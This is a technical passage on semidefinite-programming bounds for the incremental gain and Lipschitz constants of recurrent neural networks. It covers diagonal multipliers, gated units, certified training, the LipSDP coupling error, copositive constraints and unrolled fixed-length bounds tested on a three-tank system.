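pᵢΔwᵢ² + 2pᵢΔwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) = pᵢΔvᵢ² − pᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ)² ≤ pᵢΔvᵢ²
```

to the left side of the dissipation inequality. If the output is a linear function of the state x, the activations now drop out. It is enough to check the inequality for the linear system x⁺ = Wx + Uu with the diagonal storage matrix P.

D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2023), in *An Incremental Input-to-State Stability Condition for a Class of Recurrent Neural Networks*, arrive at a test of this type by another route. If every neuron has a nonlinear activation with Lipschitz constant 1, their condition is that some diagonal P ≻ 0 satisfies

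```
WᵀPW − P ≺ 0
```

The smaller matrix above gives the same condition when Λ = P. The proof by D'Amico and colleagues uses only the Lipschitz constants of the activations, so it also covers activations that decrease in places, such as GELU, once the rows of W have been multiplied by those constants. P may have off-diagonal entries between units whose activation is the identity. The test establishes incremental input-to-state stability but does not compute a gain. D'Amico and colleagues prove that every echo state network (a recurrent network with sparse, random internal connections) that passes the simpler test ‖W‖ < 1 also passes this one, as do some that fail the simpler test.

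A chain of two neurons shows what unequal entries of P can do:

```
x₁⁺ = φ(4x₂),   x₂⁺ = φ(u),   y = x₁
```

The input reaches the output after two steps, magnified by at most 4, and nothing flows back. But W has norm 4, so a test based on ‖W‖ < 1 rejects the network. With P = Λ = diag(p₁, p₂), the dissipation inequality reduces to

```
16p₁Δx₂² + p₂Δu² − p₁Δx₁² − p₂Δx₂² + Δx₁² − γ²Δu² ≤ 0
```

The condition holds with p₁ = 1, p₂ = 16 and γ = 4, and this γ is the exact gain for ReLU. p₂ must be larger than p₁ because a difference in the second neuron's state grows fourfold before it reaches the output.

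The full program allows a diagonal P, but it also allows off-diagonal entries and a Λ different from P. Its bound is therefore never worse than the diagonal one, though the full P has many more unknowns.

### The size of the program

A symmetric n-by-n matrix has n(n + 1)/2 free entries. For a basic network with a 256-dimensional state, P has 32,896 unknowns, Λ has 256, and γ² is one more, for a total of 33,153. This total does not depend on the sequence length. Unrolling the same network over 1,000 steps would give us 256,000 activations to constrain instead of 256.

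The number of unknowns still grows roughly with the square of the state dimension. At each iteration, a general-purpose interior-point solver typically solves a linear system with one equation per unknown. For 33,153 unknowns, the full matrix of that system has about 1.1 billion entries and takes about 8.8 gigabytes in double precision. Doubling the state dimension multiplies that memory by about 16. Restricting P to be diagonal reduces the number of unknowns to 513 but may loosen the bound.

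When a network has many activations but few states, the storage matrix is small, but the LMI can still be too large for memory because it has at least one row for every neuron. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, study a deep feed-forward network connected in a loop with a small linear system. The loop is a recurrent system in which all the network's layers run within one time step. On a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, they solved the full LMI for 60 layers of 50 neurons but ran out of memory at 80 layers.

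A method that takes less computation is to find a Lipschitz bound for the feed-forward network first, then analyse the loop using only that number. The second LMI no longer grows with depth, but it contains no other information about how the network and the linear system interact. Wang and colleagues developed an intermediate method that eliminates the layers one at a time and describes the network's connection to the linear system with several matrices instead of one number. For a simulated spacecraft docking controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the full LMI gave the tightest upper bound on the incremental gain, 1.15, compared with 1.23 from the intermediate method and at best 1.79 from a single Lipschitz number. On one of their synthetic loops, the intermediate method also gave an upper bound of 6.92 with a 5,000-layer network.

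### Stacked layers

A recurrent network with several layers needs no new theory, provided that w contains the activation outputs of every layer. Consider two layers:

```
x₁⁺ = φ(W₁x₁ + U₁u + b₁)
x₂⁺ = φ(W₂x₂ + U₂x₁⁺ + b₂)
```

Here U₂ sits below the diagonal in D₁₁. The matrix C₁ has W₁ and W₂ as its diagonal blocks, and D₁₂ has U₁ on top and zero below. Each layer has its own block of multipliers in Λ. If each layer of a deep network reads only the one before it, the multiplier part of the LMI has nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and next to it. Wang and colleagues' layer-by-layer elimination relies on this pattern.

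The storage matrix P covers the states of all layers, so for two layers of 256 neurons it is 512 × 512 and has 131,328 independent entries. Bounding each layer separately and multiplying the resulting gains, γ₁ and γ₂, also gives an upper bound, but the bound from the joint program is never larger. To see why, suppose the first layer's dissipation inequality is multiplied by γ₂² and added to the second layer's. The signal between the layers cancels, leaving a valid inequality for the whole network with gain γ₁γ₂ and storage matrix diag(γ₂²P₁, P₂), which is one of the candidates in the joint program.

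The product of the layers' gains can be much larger than the gain of the whole network. Suppose the first layer is a single neuron with recurrent weight −0.9, the second is a single neuron with recurrent weight 0.9, and all other weights are 1. Each layer has a gain of 10, so the product is 100. But the first layer amplifies alternating signals, and the second amplifies constant ones. If the activations were linear, either kind of signal would grow tenfold in one layer and shrink by a factor of 1.9 in the other, and the gain of the pair would be about 5.3. With ReLU, the activations can switch on and off, so the true gain may be higher, but only a joint analysis can account for the layers amplifying different signals.

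### Products in gated networks

The products that keep LSTMs out of the feedback form also occur in gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU updates its state h by

```
h⁺ = (1 − z) ⊙ h + z ⊙ h̃
```

where the gate z is a sigmoid of the input and state, h̃ is a candidate for the new state, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The trouble appears when we subtract two trajectories. For one entry of a product,

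```
zᵃhᵃ − zᵇhᵇ = zᵃΔh + hᵇΔz
```

The coefficients zᵃ and hᵇ are signals from the two runs and vary from step to step. The gate always lies between 0 and 1, but the slope restriction on the activations does not bound hᵇ. The product therefore has no slope bound that holds for every state, so there is no quadratic constraint to put in the LMI.

Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, found a related obstacle when trying to prove that a control loop containing a GRU is stable. They could write the GRU as a linear system connected to nonlinear functions, but some of those functions were products of two signals. Their stability test uses integrals of the activations, and for a typical product of several variables the integral depends on the path, so it does not define a single storage function. This argument applies to their type of storage function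 and does not rule out every quadratic method for gated networks.

Hilgert and Schwung then changed the cell by replacing the gate z with a trained constant and having the other gate enter the candidate state through a sum instead of a product. The remaining nonlinearities are all scalar activations, so the gain LMI would apply to this cell too, although they tested only for stability. On a NASA dataset for predicting the remaining life of jet engines, they report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary GRUs and LSTMs. But the new cell forgets at a fixed rate, whereas a GRU can vary how much it keeps depending on its input, and one benchmark is little evidence that other tasks don't need this ability.

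The alternative is to keep the products and limit the signals. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks*, analyse a simplified GRU with a single gate. They assume that every input and every entry of the initial state lies in [−1, 1]. Each new state is a weighted average of the old state and a tanh, so it stays within the same limits, and hᵇ in the formula above is at most 1 in magnitude. From this bound, they derive conditions on the norms of the weight matrices that guarantee incremental input-to-state stability. The conditions are easy to check and need no semidefinite program, but they rely on worst-case norms and yield no ℓ2 gain. Unlike the LMI for ungated networks, they also require limits on the inputs and states.

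### Fixed weights and training

Everything so far concerns a trained network, whose weights are constants, so an entry such as ΛW is linear in the unknown Λ. During training W is also unknown, so ΛW is a product of two unknowns and the constraint is no longer jointly convex in W, P and Λ.

The set of acceptable weight matrices is not convex either. Manchester, Revay and Wang illustrate this for linear systems with the matrices

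```
W₁ = [ 0.5  2 ]     W₂ = [ 0   0  ]     average = [ 0.25   1   ]
     [  0   0 ]          [ 2  0.5 ]               [  1   0.25  ]
```

W₁ and W₂ are stable, but their average has an eigenvalue of 1.25. The example also works for ReLU networks. A diagonal P proves that the gain is finite when the recurrent weights are W₁ or W₂, but when they are the average, the state (1, 1) grows by a factor of 1.25 at every step with zero input and no bias.

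The remedy is to train different parameters. Manchester and colleagues treat the product C̃ = ΛC₁ as a single unknown. The constraint is linear in C̃ and Λ, and since every λᵢ is positive, one can recover C₁ = Λ⁻¹C̃ afterwards. For the state equation, Revay and colleagues introduce an invertible matrix E and write

```
E x⁺ = F x + K₁ w + K₂ u
```

with the bias left out. They use V(Δx) = ΔxᵀEᵀP⁻¹EΔx as the storage function. The dissipation inequality contains −V(Δx), which is not convex in E and P, so they replace its matrix with a linear upper bound:

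```
−EᵀP⁻¹E ⪯ P − E − Eᵀ
```

Expanding (E − P)ᵀP⁻¹(E − P) ⪰ 0 gives EᵀP⁻¹E ⪰ E + Eᵀ − P. The two sides are equal when E = P, so replacing the left side with the right excludes no network that has a strict certificate under the original LMI. The resulting constraint is jointly convex in the new weights, P, and Λ. The training error is still not convex in the weights, so training can end in a local minimum.

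Revay and colleagues enforced the constraint with a barrier term that grows without limit as the matrix approaches singularity, and each training epoch took about twice as long as for an LSTM. Later recurrent equilibrium networks avoid the barrier. Because they allow a full matrix D₁₁, one can start from any square matrix X, form XXᵀ + εI with a small ε > 0, and compute weights from it that satisfy the LMI. Ordinary gradient descent on X then produces a certified network at every step.

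The certificate found during training may not be the best one for the final weights. After training, one can fix the weights and minimise γ² over P and Λ alone. The training certificate is feasible for this program, so the new bound is at most the old one.

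## Stronger constraints on the activations, and which fail for differences

The diagonal constraint uses only the fact that each neuron's activation has slopes between 0 and 1. It would still hold if the activations differed between neurons or changed between steps. In practice, all the neurons in a network usually apply the same function at every step. Control engineers have used this fact to tighten bounds on the ordinary gain, in one recent example by a factor of more than ten. But most of the constraints they add are false for differences between two trajectories, so a program that includes them can return a number below the true incremental gain.

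### Coupling neurons and time steps

If two neurons apply the same φ, then (v₁, w₁) and (v₂, w₂) are points on the same graph, and the line between them has a slope in [0,1]. Hence

```
(w₁ − w₂) ((v₁ − v₂) − (w₁ − w₂)) ≥ 0
```

This coupled constraint compares two neurons on a single trajectory. A semidefinite program can include one such constraint for every pair of neurons, each with its own nonnegative multiplier. The two points it compares can also come from different time steps, because φ does not change over time.

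ReLU satisfies further constraints. Its output w is never negative and never less than v, so for any neurons i and j

```
wᵢwⱼ ≥ 0,    (wᵢ − vᵢ)(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0,    wᵢ(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0
```

In addition, w(v − w) is always zero, so its multiplier can have either sign. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* proves that these constraints make the coupled slope constraints redundant. For a single pair, this follows from expanding the product. The terms w₁(v₁ − w₁) and w₂(v₂ − w₂) vanish, which leaves w₁(w₂ − v₂) + w₂(w₁ − v₁) ≥ 0.

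In March 2026, Vahedi Noori and colleagues measured how much such constraints help on a recurrent network with two neurons. Each neuron's input is an external signal plus two memories of the neurons' past outputs, which decay by 2% to 9% per step. The network's output is that of the first neuron. They bounded the ordinary gain in two ways. The first treats N + 1 consecutive steps as one step of a larger network and couples the activations within each block. The second uses dynamic multipliers to couple every step with the N steps before it.

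| Constraints | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, in blocks | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |
| Slope, dynamic | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| ReLU, in blocks | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| ReLU, dynamic | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |

The bound falls from 14.22 with static slope constraints to 4.017 with static ReLU constraints, and to 1.136 with dynamic ReLU constraints at N = 3. Even without the special properties of ReLU, adding one earlier time step to the slope constraints reduces the bound from 14.22 to 1.787. Coupling time steps enlarges the state, because the storage function must also include past values of v and w. At N = 3 this adds 12 states to the original 4, but the largest of these programs still took only 1.3 seconds.

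The value 1.136 is not an upper bound on this network's incremental gain. As in the earlier one-neuron example, a constant input can hold both neurons at positive values, where small differences obey the linear system with φ(v) = v. That system's gain is about 1.70, reached by perturbations that repeat roughly every 17 steps, so the network's incremental gain is at least about 1.70. The dynamic slope bound is 1.698, and no bound that covers all activations with slopes in [0,1] can be lower, because φ(v) = v is one of them.

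The standard incremental program cannot return less than 14.22 for this network. Its matrix inequality is the same as the one for the ordinary gain with diagonal multipliers, and the 14.22 already includes coupling between the neurons. The best bound the diagonal program could give is therefore at least eight times the known lower bound.

### The same constraints applied to differences

Take two ReLU neurons and two trajectories. Between the first trajectory and the second, the first neuron's input rises from 1 to 2, and the second neuron's rises from −2 to −1. Then Δv₁ = Δv₂ = 1, but only the first neuron is active, so Δw = (1, 0). If we put these differences into the coupled constraint, we get

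```
(Δv₁ − Δv₂)(Δw₁ − Δw₂) − (Δw₁ − Δw₂)²  =  0·1 − 1²  =  −1
```

The constraint fails because the differences lie on the graphs of different functions. The point (Δv₁, Δw₁) is on the graph of δ ↦ φ(1 + δ) − φ(1), while (Δv₂, Δw₂) is on the graph of δ ↦ φ(−2 + δ) − φ(−2). Both functions have slopes in [0,1], but this does not restrict the slope of a line from one graph to the other, and in this example the line between the two points is vertical.

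The same numbers work for one neuron at two time steps. Suppose it receives 1 then −2 on the first trajectory, and 2 then −1 on the second. Its input differs by 1 between the trajectories at both steps, but its output differs by 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, so the coupled expression is again −1.

The constraints specific to ReLU fail as well:

| Constraint on values | For differences | Example |
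|---|---|---|
| w(v − w) = 0 | only ≥ 0 holds | input goes from −1 to 1: Δv = 2, Δw = 1 |
| wᵢwⱼ ≥ 0 | fails | one active neuron rises and another falls |
| wᵢ(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0 | fails | Δwᵢ = 1, Δvⱼ = 1, Δwⱼ = 0 |
| coupled slope constraint | fails | Δv = (1, 1), Δw = (1, 0) |

No quadratic constraint on Δv and Δw can make use of the fact that neurons share an activation. If a ReLU neuron's input rises by 1, its output can rise by any amount between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the rise happens above zero. Each neuron has its own starting point at each step, so every combination of slopes in [0,1] can occur. A constraint that holds for all differences of ReLU must therefore hold for every combination, as if the neurons had unrelated activations.

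The same is true of tanh. For small differences around a point v, Δw/Δv is close to the derivative at v, which takes every value above 0 and up to 1. Shrinking all the differences by a common factor does not change the sign of a quadratic expression, so ReLU and tanh satisfy the same quadratic constraints on differences. Because the bound of 2 for the earlier network y = φ(u) − φ(−u) is exact for tanh, a better choice of these constraints cannot lower it for ReLU, whose true gain is 1.

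### Dynamic multipliers

The best-known dynamic multipliers go back to O'Shea, and to Zames and Falb, in the late 1960s. A simple one turns the statement that v and w have a nonnegative product into

```
Σ_t  w_t (v_t − h v_{t−1}) ≥ 0,     0 ≤ h ≤ 1
```

for any nondecreasing φ with φ(0) = 0 and a trajectory with v = 0 before the first step. The proof uses the integral F of φ, which is convex. Convexity gives

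```
F(v_t) − F(v_{t−1}) ≤ (v_t − v_{t−1}) w_t
```

Summing over time cancels all the F terms on the left except the first and last. What remains is nonnegative, so Σ w_t v_{t−1} can't exceed Σ w_t v_t. General multipliers combine many delays, including negative ones, which use future values. Versions for slopes in [0,1] replace v with v − w.

For differences, the function changes at every step, because its shift depends on where the first trajectory is. Its integral changes too, so the F terms no longer cancel. The inequality fails in a two-step example with h = 1/2. At the first step, let a ReLU neuron's input be −4 on the first trajectory and −1 on the second. At the second step, let the inputs be 1 and 2, with no difference afterwards. Then Δv = (3, 1) and Δw = (0, 1), and the sum is 1·(1 − 3/2) = −1/2. For any other h above 0, the inequality also fails if the two inputs at the first step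 are negative and far enough apart.

According to Heath and colleagues, Kulkarni and Safonov showed in 2002 that dynamic multipliers do not in general preserve the incremental positivity of a nonlinearity, the property that ΣΔwΔv ≥ 0 for every pair of inputs. Kulkarni and Safonov also found it ironic that the definition of stability Zames and Falb used for their multipliers in 1968 does not require continuity, even though Zames had earlier argued for it.

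The saturation loop of Heath and Carrasco, whose step responses came up earlier, shows how much the bounds loosen when only constraints that hold for differences are allowed. At g = 0.6, a constant multiplier gives a bound of 16.3 on the gain from the external signal to the saturation's input. Its constraint holds for differences, so 16.3 also bounds the incremental gain. The dynamic multiplier 1 − 0.66z⁻¹, where z⁻¹ is a delay of one step, reduces the bound to 4.18, but only for the ordinary gain and the gain around a constant input. At g = 0.8, the constant multiplier no longer works. A dynamic one still gives a bound of 12.9, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for arbitrary pairs of inputs. At g = 1, the incremental gain is infinite, yet the multiplier 1 + 0.9z still gives a finite bound on the ordinary gain. Adding dynamic multipliers to the incremental program could therefore produce a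 finite "bound" on an infinite incremental gain.

Some dynamic multipliers remain valid if one of the two trajectories is periodic. The shifted function then repeats with the same period, so the F terms cancel between steps that are a whole number of periods apart. Altshuller introduced multipliers that link only such steps. Heath and colleagues prove that these are the only O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers that remain valid for every nonlinearity with that period. If a suitable multiplier of this kind exists for a given loop and input period, and the loop has a periodic response to that input, then the response is unique and attracts every other trajectory. The multiplier also bounds the gain from input deviations to deviations from this response.

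That would be useful for a predictor with a known daily cycle, but it compares trajectories only with periodic ones of a chosen period. Covering every period requires a suitable multiplier for each, and Heath and colleagues show that these multipliers all exist only if the circle criterion also holds. The circle criterion is the frequency-domain test that corresponds to a constant multiplier, so a loop that passes for every period already has a finite incremental gain by this simpler test.

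Another response is to restrict the linear part of the system. In *A note on incremental stability of externally positive Lurie systems*, Drummond, Guiver and Turner (2025) prove incremental stability properties for loops whose linear part turns nonnegative inputs into nonnegative outputs. Miller warns that Zames–Falb-type multipliers can give invalid certificates for differences, and requires all the system's matrices to have nonnegative entries. Absolute differences then obey a linear inequality, and linear programming can bound incremental gains measured by sums or maxima instead of ℓ2 norms. For a population model with five age groups and activation slopes of at most 0.05, Miller calculated that the largest output difference at any time is at most 5.07 times the largest input difference. The linear programs gave no bound once the slopes could reach 0.125. Trained recurrent networks usually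 have weights of both signs, so this method usually doesn't apply to them.

### LipSDP and the cosine network

The error of coupling differences appeared in an influential program for feed-forward networks. LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, came in three variants:

| Variant | Multipliers for n neurons in ℓ layers | Valid bound? |
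|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Network | one per neuron and one per pair of neurons | no |
| LipSDP-Neuron | one per neuron, n in all | yes |
| LipSDP-Layer | one per layer, ℓ in all | yes |

The Network variant was meant to be the most accurate. It included the coupled constraint for every pair of neurons because they all apply the same activation. The proof correctly establishes the constraint for values, but then applies it to the shifted functions δ ↦ φ(vᵢ + δ) − φ(vᵢ) as if they were the same for every neuron.

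Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found the mistake with a two-neuron network:

```
y = tanh(u + 1) − tanh(u − 1) − 0.5
```

Between −π/2 and π/2 this is within 0.085 of cos(u). Its steepest slope is about 0.93, near u = ±1.06, so its Lipschitz constant is about 0.93. In the form they gave, both neurons have input weight −1 and their biases are −1 and 1, so Δv₁ = Δv₂ for any change of input. The output difference is Δy = Δw₂ − Δw₁. With multiplier λ, the coupled constraint becomes

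```
2λ(Δw₁ − Δw₂)((Δv₁ − Δv₂) − (Δw₁ − Δw₂))  =  −2λΔy²  ≥  0
```

This can only be true if Δy = 0. With it, the program is feasible for every positive bound, so it wrongly certifies that an approximate cosine is constant. The network would be constant if its biases were equal, but with biases of −1 and 1, one neuron can be near its steepest point while the other is almost flat. The program doesn't include the biases, so to be valid it must cover every choice of them.

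Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the coupled bounds were nearly equal to a simple lower bound, the norm of the product of the weight matrices, and took this as a sign of accuracy. For the cosine network, that lower bound and the false upper bound are both zero, so they agree even though both are far from 0.93.

Pauli and colleagues also used two ReLU neurons to construct a counterexample to the constraint. For the inputs they list, the expression equals −3 rather than the printed −2, but any negative value is enough to disprove the constraint. They proposed restricting the multipliers to a diagonal matrix, and used that version to keep the Lipschitz bound small during training.

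The correction does not affect the other two variants, LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer, or the comparison on handwritten-digit classifiers, in which Fazlyab and colleagues used them. LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes for a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons. It took about the same time for a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each, which they split into five-layer pieces whose bounds they multiplied.

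### The complete set of incremental constraints

Diagonal multipliers lose nothing by ignoring that the activations are the same, but they can lose accuracy because they allow only weighted sums of the individual slope restrictions. Some quadratic inequalities follow from several slope restrictions together without being a weighted sum of them. With one neuron, a standard result called the S-lemma rules out such inequalities, apart from those that hold for all vectors, but they do exist with two neurons.

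Consider y = φ(pᵀu) + φ(qᵀu), where p and q are unit vectors 120° apart. If the neurons' difference quotients are s₁ and s₂, then

```
Δy = (s₁p + s₂q)ᵀΔu,     |s₁p + s₂q|² = s₁² + s₂² − s₁s₂ ≤ 1
```

so the Lipschitz constant is 1. By symmetry, the diagonal program can use the same multiplier λ for both neurons. It then requires the squared bound ρ to be at least 3λ/4 and at least λ²/(4(λ − 1)). The best choice is λ = 3/2, where both limits equal 9/8, and the bound is √(9/8), or about 1.061. The missing inequality is

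```
(Δw₁ + Δw₂)² ≤ (4/3)(Δv₁² + Δv₁Δv₂ + Δv₂²)
```

It holds for every pair of slopes in [0,1], and its right side equals |Δu|², so it proves the exact value at once.

The paper on the complete set describes all such inequalities for ReLU. Its authors write the inputs on the two trajectories as signs times absolute values. Once the signs are fixed, each neuron is either active or inactive on each trajectory, and Δv and Δw are linear functions of the absolute values. A quadratic constraint then becomes a quadratic form that must be nonnegative whenever its arguments are nonnegative. A symmetric matrix M with this property, zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every z with nonnegative entries, is copositive. For example, the matrix

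```
[ 0  1 ]
[ 1  0 ]
```

is copositive, because its quadratic form is 2z₁z₂, but it is not positive semidefinite. With n neurons and two trajectories there are 2ⁿ · 2ⁿ = 4ⁿ sign patterns. A quadratic constraint holds for all differences of ReLU exactly when all 4ⁿ of the resulting matrices are copositive.

The corresponding set for values on one trajectory has 2ⁿ conditions, and only ReLU and its mirror image −φ(−v) satisfy every constraint in it. The incremental set cannot distinguish ReLU from tanh, since both satisfy all of its constraints.

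The number of conditions grows from 16 for two neurons to about a million for ten and about 10¹⁵⁴ for 256. Each condition is also hard to check, because deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete. The usual substitute requires M to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with nonnegative entries. Every such sum is copositive, so the constraints it admits are all valid. The converse holds only up to size 4, and the incremental matrices have size 2n, so beyond two neurons the substitute can miss some valid constraints.

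In the feed-forward example from the first section, the bound falls from 1.2528 to 1.1817 and meets the sampled lower bound. The network has three neurons and so 64 conditions, and the calculation took 3.6 seconds instead of 0.3. We can check the answer by hand. The output difference is linear in each neuron's slope, so the worst case has every slope at 0 or 1, and we only need to multiply the weights together for the eight on/off patterns. The largest norm is 1.1817, with all three neurons on. The first layer's two weight vectors, scaled by the second layer's weights, are almost equally long and about 120° apart. This is nearly the network above, and the diagonal bound is too large by almost the same 6%.

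While studying examples of this kind, the authors also found a cheaper set of constraints, with one inequality for each pair of neurons:

```
(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ 0
```

If Δv₁ and Δv₂ have the same sign, then so do Δw₁ and Δw₂, and both terms are nonnegative. If the signs differ, slope restriction gives Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ Δv₁Δv₂, and the left side is at least Δv₁² + Δv₂². The number of these constraints grows with the square of n instead of exponentially. On the three-neuron example, they left the bound unchanged at 1.2528. They can help elsewhere, though perhaps not by much. For y = φ(pᵀu) − φ(qᵀu) with unit vectors whose inner product is 0.9, they remove about two thirds of the diagonal program's 0.14% error.

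### Use in recurrent networks

Nobody appears to have applied the complete incremental set, or the one that takes less computation, to the incremental gain of a recurrent network. The recurrent example in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* concerns the ordinary gain of a system with four ReLU neurons, where a parameter α scales their effect on the rest of the system. With the simpler ReLU constraints, the program gave no bound once α reached 0.699, but with the complete set for values it gave one up to about 1.10. The later work on dynamic constraints also bounds only the ordinary gain, and Vahedi Noori and colleagues leave combining it with copositive constraints to future research.

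There is no theoretical obstacle to the incremental version. An incremental constraint that holds at every step can replace the diagonal multiplier term in the dissipation inequality, and the proof by summation over time stays the same. The result would never be worse than the diagonal bound. The cheaper constraints also hold between time steps, since their proof needs only the two slope restrictions:

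```
(Δv_t − Δv_{t−1})² + 2Δw_tΔw_{t−1} ≥ 0
```

Some constraints that couple time steps are therefore valid for differences, although the classical multipliers are not. How much these constraints would tighten the bound for a trained recurrent network is unknown.

To use the fact that the activations are ReLU, a program would have to constrain the values on both trajectories, and not only their differences. For y = φ(u) − φ(−u), set v₁ = u and v₂ = −u. Since w(v − w) = 0 for both neurons,

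```
w₁w₂ + (w₁ − v₁)(w₂ − v₂) = −(y − u)²
```

The ReLU constraints make the left side nonnegative, so y = u on every trajectory and the gain is exactly 1, whereas constraints on differences cannot give a bound below 2. In a recurrent network, this approach would need a storage function of both states, which doubles the size of P. The biases would no longer cancel and would have to enter the matrix inequality as constants.

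## Bounds for sequences of fixed length and for restricted inputs

If a predictor always runs for exactly 100 steps, its users only need a bound for that length. They can unroll the network, treating each step as one layer of a feed-forward network whose layers all share the same weights, and bound the Lipschitz constant of that network. Unrolling also gives finite bounds for networks whose incremental gain is infinite. For example, the network x⁺ = ReLU(−2x + u) has infinite incremental gain, but over ten steps from a fixed initial state its last output moves by at most 591 times the norm of the input change. However, unrolling makes the matrix inequality much larger.

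### The unrolled program

Hamelbeck and Schiffer call their unrolled program RNN-SDP. For a basic network with m inputs and n states, it stacks everything that happens in N steps into one vector,

```
z = (u₁, …, u_N, x₀, x₁, …, x_N)
```

which has mN + n(N + 1) entries. The initial state x₀ counts as an input alongside u₁ to u_N, and the only output is the last one, y_N. The program looks for the smallest ρ such that

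```
|Δy_N|² ≤ ρ (|Δx₀|² + |Δu₁|² + … + |Δu_N|²)
```

for all differences that the network can produce. Slope restriction again supplies the link between the steps, now with a separate diagonal multiplier matrix Λ_t for each step. With the rows in order of time, the LMI for two steps is

```
[ −ρI    0     WᵀΛ₁    0         0          ]   x₀
[  0    −ρI    UᵀΛ₁    0         0          ]   u₁
[ Λ₁W   Λ₁U   −2Λ₁     0       WᵀΛ₂         ]   x₁    ⪯ 0
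[  0     0      0     −ρI      UᵀΛ₂         ]   u₂
[  0     0     Λ₂W    Λ₂U   W_yᵀW_y − 2Λ₂   ]   x₂
```

The unknowns are ρ and the entries of Λ₁ and Λ₂. There is no storage matrix because the intermediate states themselves appear in the matrix. The square root of any feasible ρ bounds the change in y₂.

A bound on the last output does not cover earlier ones, so Hamelbeck and Schiffer solve the program N times, once for each length from 1 to N, and take the largest result, which bounds each output separately. To bound the ℓ2 norm of the whole output sequence, one would add W_yᵀW_y to the diagonal block of every state from x₁ onwards and solve a single program.

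### Errors in the initial state

Hamelbeck and Schiffer include the initial state because of applications such as model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly restarts its predictor from a new estimate of the state. Each restart can introduce an error, and the predictor may not run long enough for the error to fade.

One neuron is enough to see the effect. For x⁺ = φ(0.9x + 0.3u) with output x⁺, where φ is ReLU or tanh, the exact Lipschitz constants of the last output are:

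| Steps | Initial state may change | Initial state fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.949 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.733 | 0.645 |
| 100 | 0.688 | 0.688 |

An error in the initial state reaches the first output at 90% of its size and then fades. Errors in the inputs accumulate until old ones fade as fast as new ones arrive. After 100 steps the initial state no longer matters, and the two columns agree. If the input weight were larger than about 0.44, the first column would rise with sequence length instead of falling.

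The combined norm gives the same weight to an error of 0.1 in a hidden state and an error of 0.1 in a flow reading, although the two have different units and probably different sizes. Replacing −ρI in the x₀ block with −ρR, for a chosen positive definite matrix R, would weight them separately. Deleting the x₀ block row and column fixes the initial state.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer fault the length-independent framework for leaving out the impact of initialisation. But the proof of that bound does contain the initial state, in the term V(Δx₀) = Δx₀ᵀPΔx₀. Adding the constraint P ⪯ γ²I to the program turns this into a bound of the same form as theirs,

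```
‖Δy‖_T² ≤ γ² (‖Δu‖_T² + |Δx₀|²)
```

### The water-tank test

To test RNN-SDP, Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 tanh networks on the three-tank system from the first section, in which each tank drains into the next at a rate proportional to the square root of its level. They simulated 1,000 sequences of 100 seconds and used 70% of them for training. The training loss ignored the first 25 steps of each sequence and penalised any recurrent matrix W with norm above 1. Training stopped only once the norm was below 1, which guarantees that the constants stay bounded as the sequences lengthen.

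They then computed the bound for every length from 1 to 100 and compared it with the two lower bounds described earlier, from random sampling and gradient ascent. For each network, they ran gradient ascent from five random starting points and kept the best result. At length 1, the certified bound averaged less than 1% above the gradient ascent bound across the networks. The gap widened with length and settled at about 30%. All the estimates fell at first, as in the first column of the table above, and levelled off by about length 10.

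Since the average bound is highest at length 1, the largest bound over all lengths will often be the one for length 1. That bound is tight, but it mostly measures sensitivity to the initial state. The looser bounds at long lengths are the relevant ones for an operator who trusts the initial levels and worries about faulty flow meters.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute the 30% gap to approximation errors that compound from step to step, rather than to a weak search. The test cannot determine whether they are right, because it shows only that the true constant lies between the two numbers. The biases may explain part of the gap. The program does not include them, so its bound can never be lower than the constant of the linear network with φ(v) = v. A tanh network reaches that constant only if every neuron's argument stays close to zero, where tanh is steepest. At length 1, a suitable choice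 of x₀ and u₁ can usually achieve this. But then x₁ is also close to zero, and at the next step the three inflows alone would have to cancel the biases of all the neurons, which is generally impossible with more than three neurons. Some neurons then operate where tanh is flatter, which makes the network less sensitive than the linear one.

The comparison did not include a length-independent bound. One exists for all 100 networks, because ‖W‖ < 1 is enough to make the semidefinite program for that bound feasible.

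### Local slopes

Hamelbeck and Schiffer also tried to tighten the bound by restricting every input to [−1, 1], the range to which engineers often scale their data. A neuron whose argument stays within a known interval uses only part of the activation's graph, and its slopes may then lie in a narrower interval [α, β] than [0, 1]. The constraint for that neuron becomes

```
(Δw − αΔv)(βΔv − Δw) ≥ 0
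```

They find the intervals one step at a time. A tanh state always lies between −1 and 1, so x₀ starts with that range. Given ranges for the old state and the input, the argument of neuron i is largest when every term of the sum Wx + Uu + b takes its largest possible value, and smallest when every term takes its smallest. If the resulting interval is [l, h], then

```
α = 1/cosh²(max(|l|, |h|))
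β = 1                          if the interval contains 0
β = 1/cosh²(min(|l|, |h|))     otherwise
```

and the new state lies between tanh(l) and tanh(h), which gives the range for the next step.

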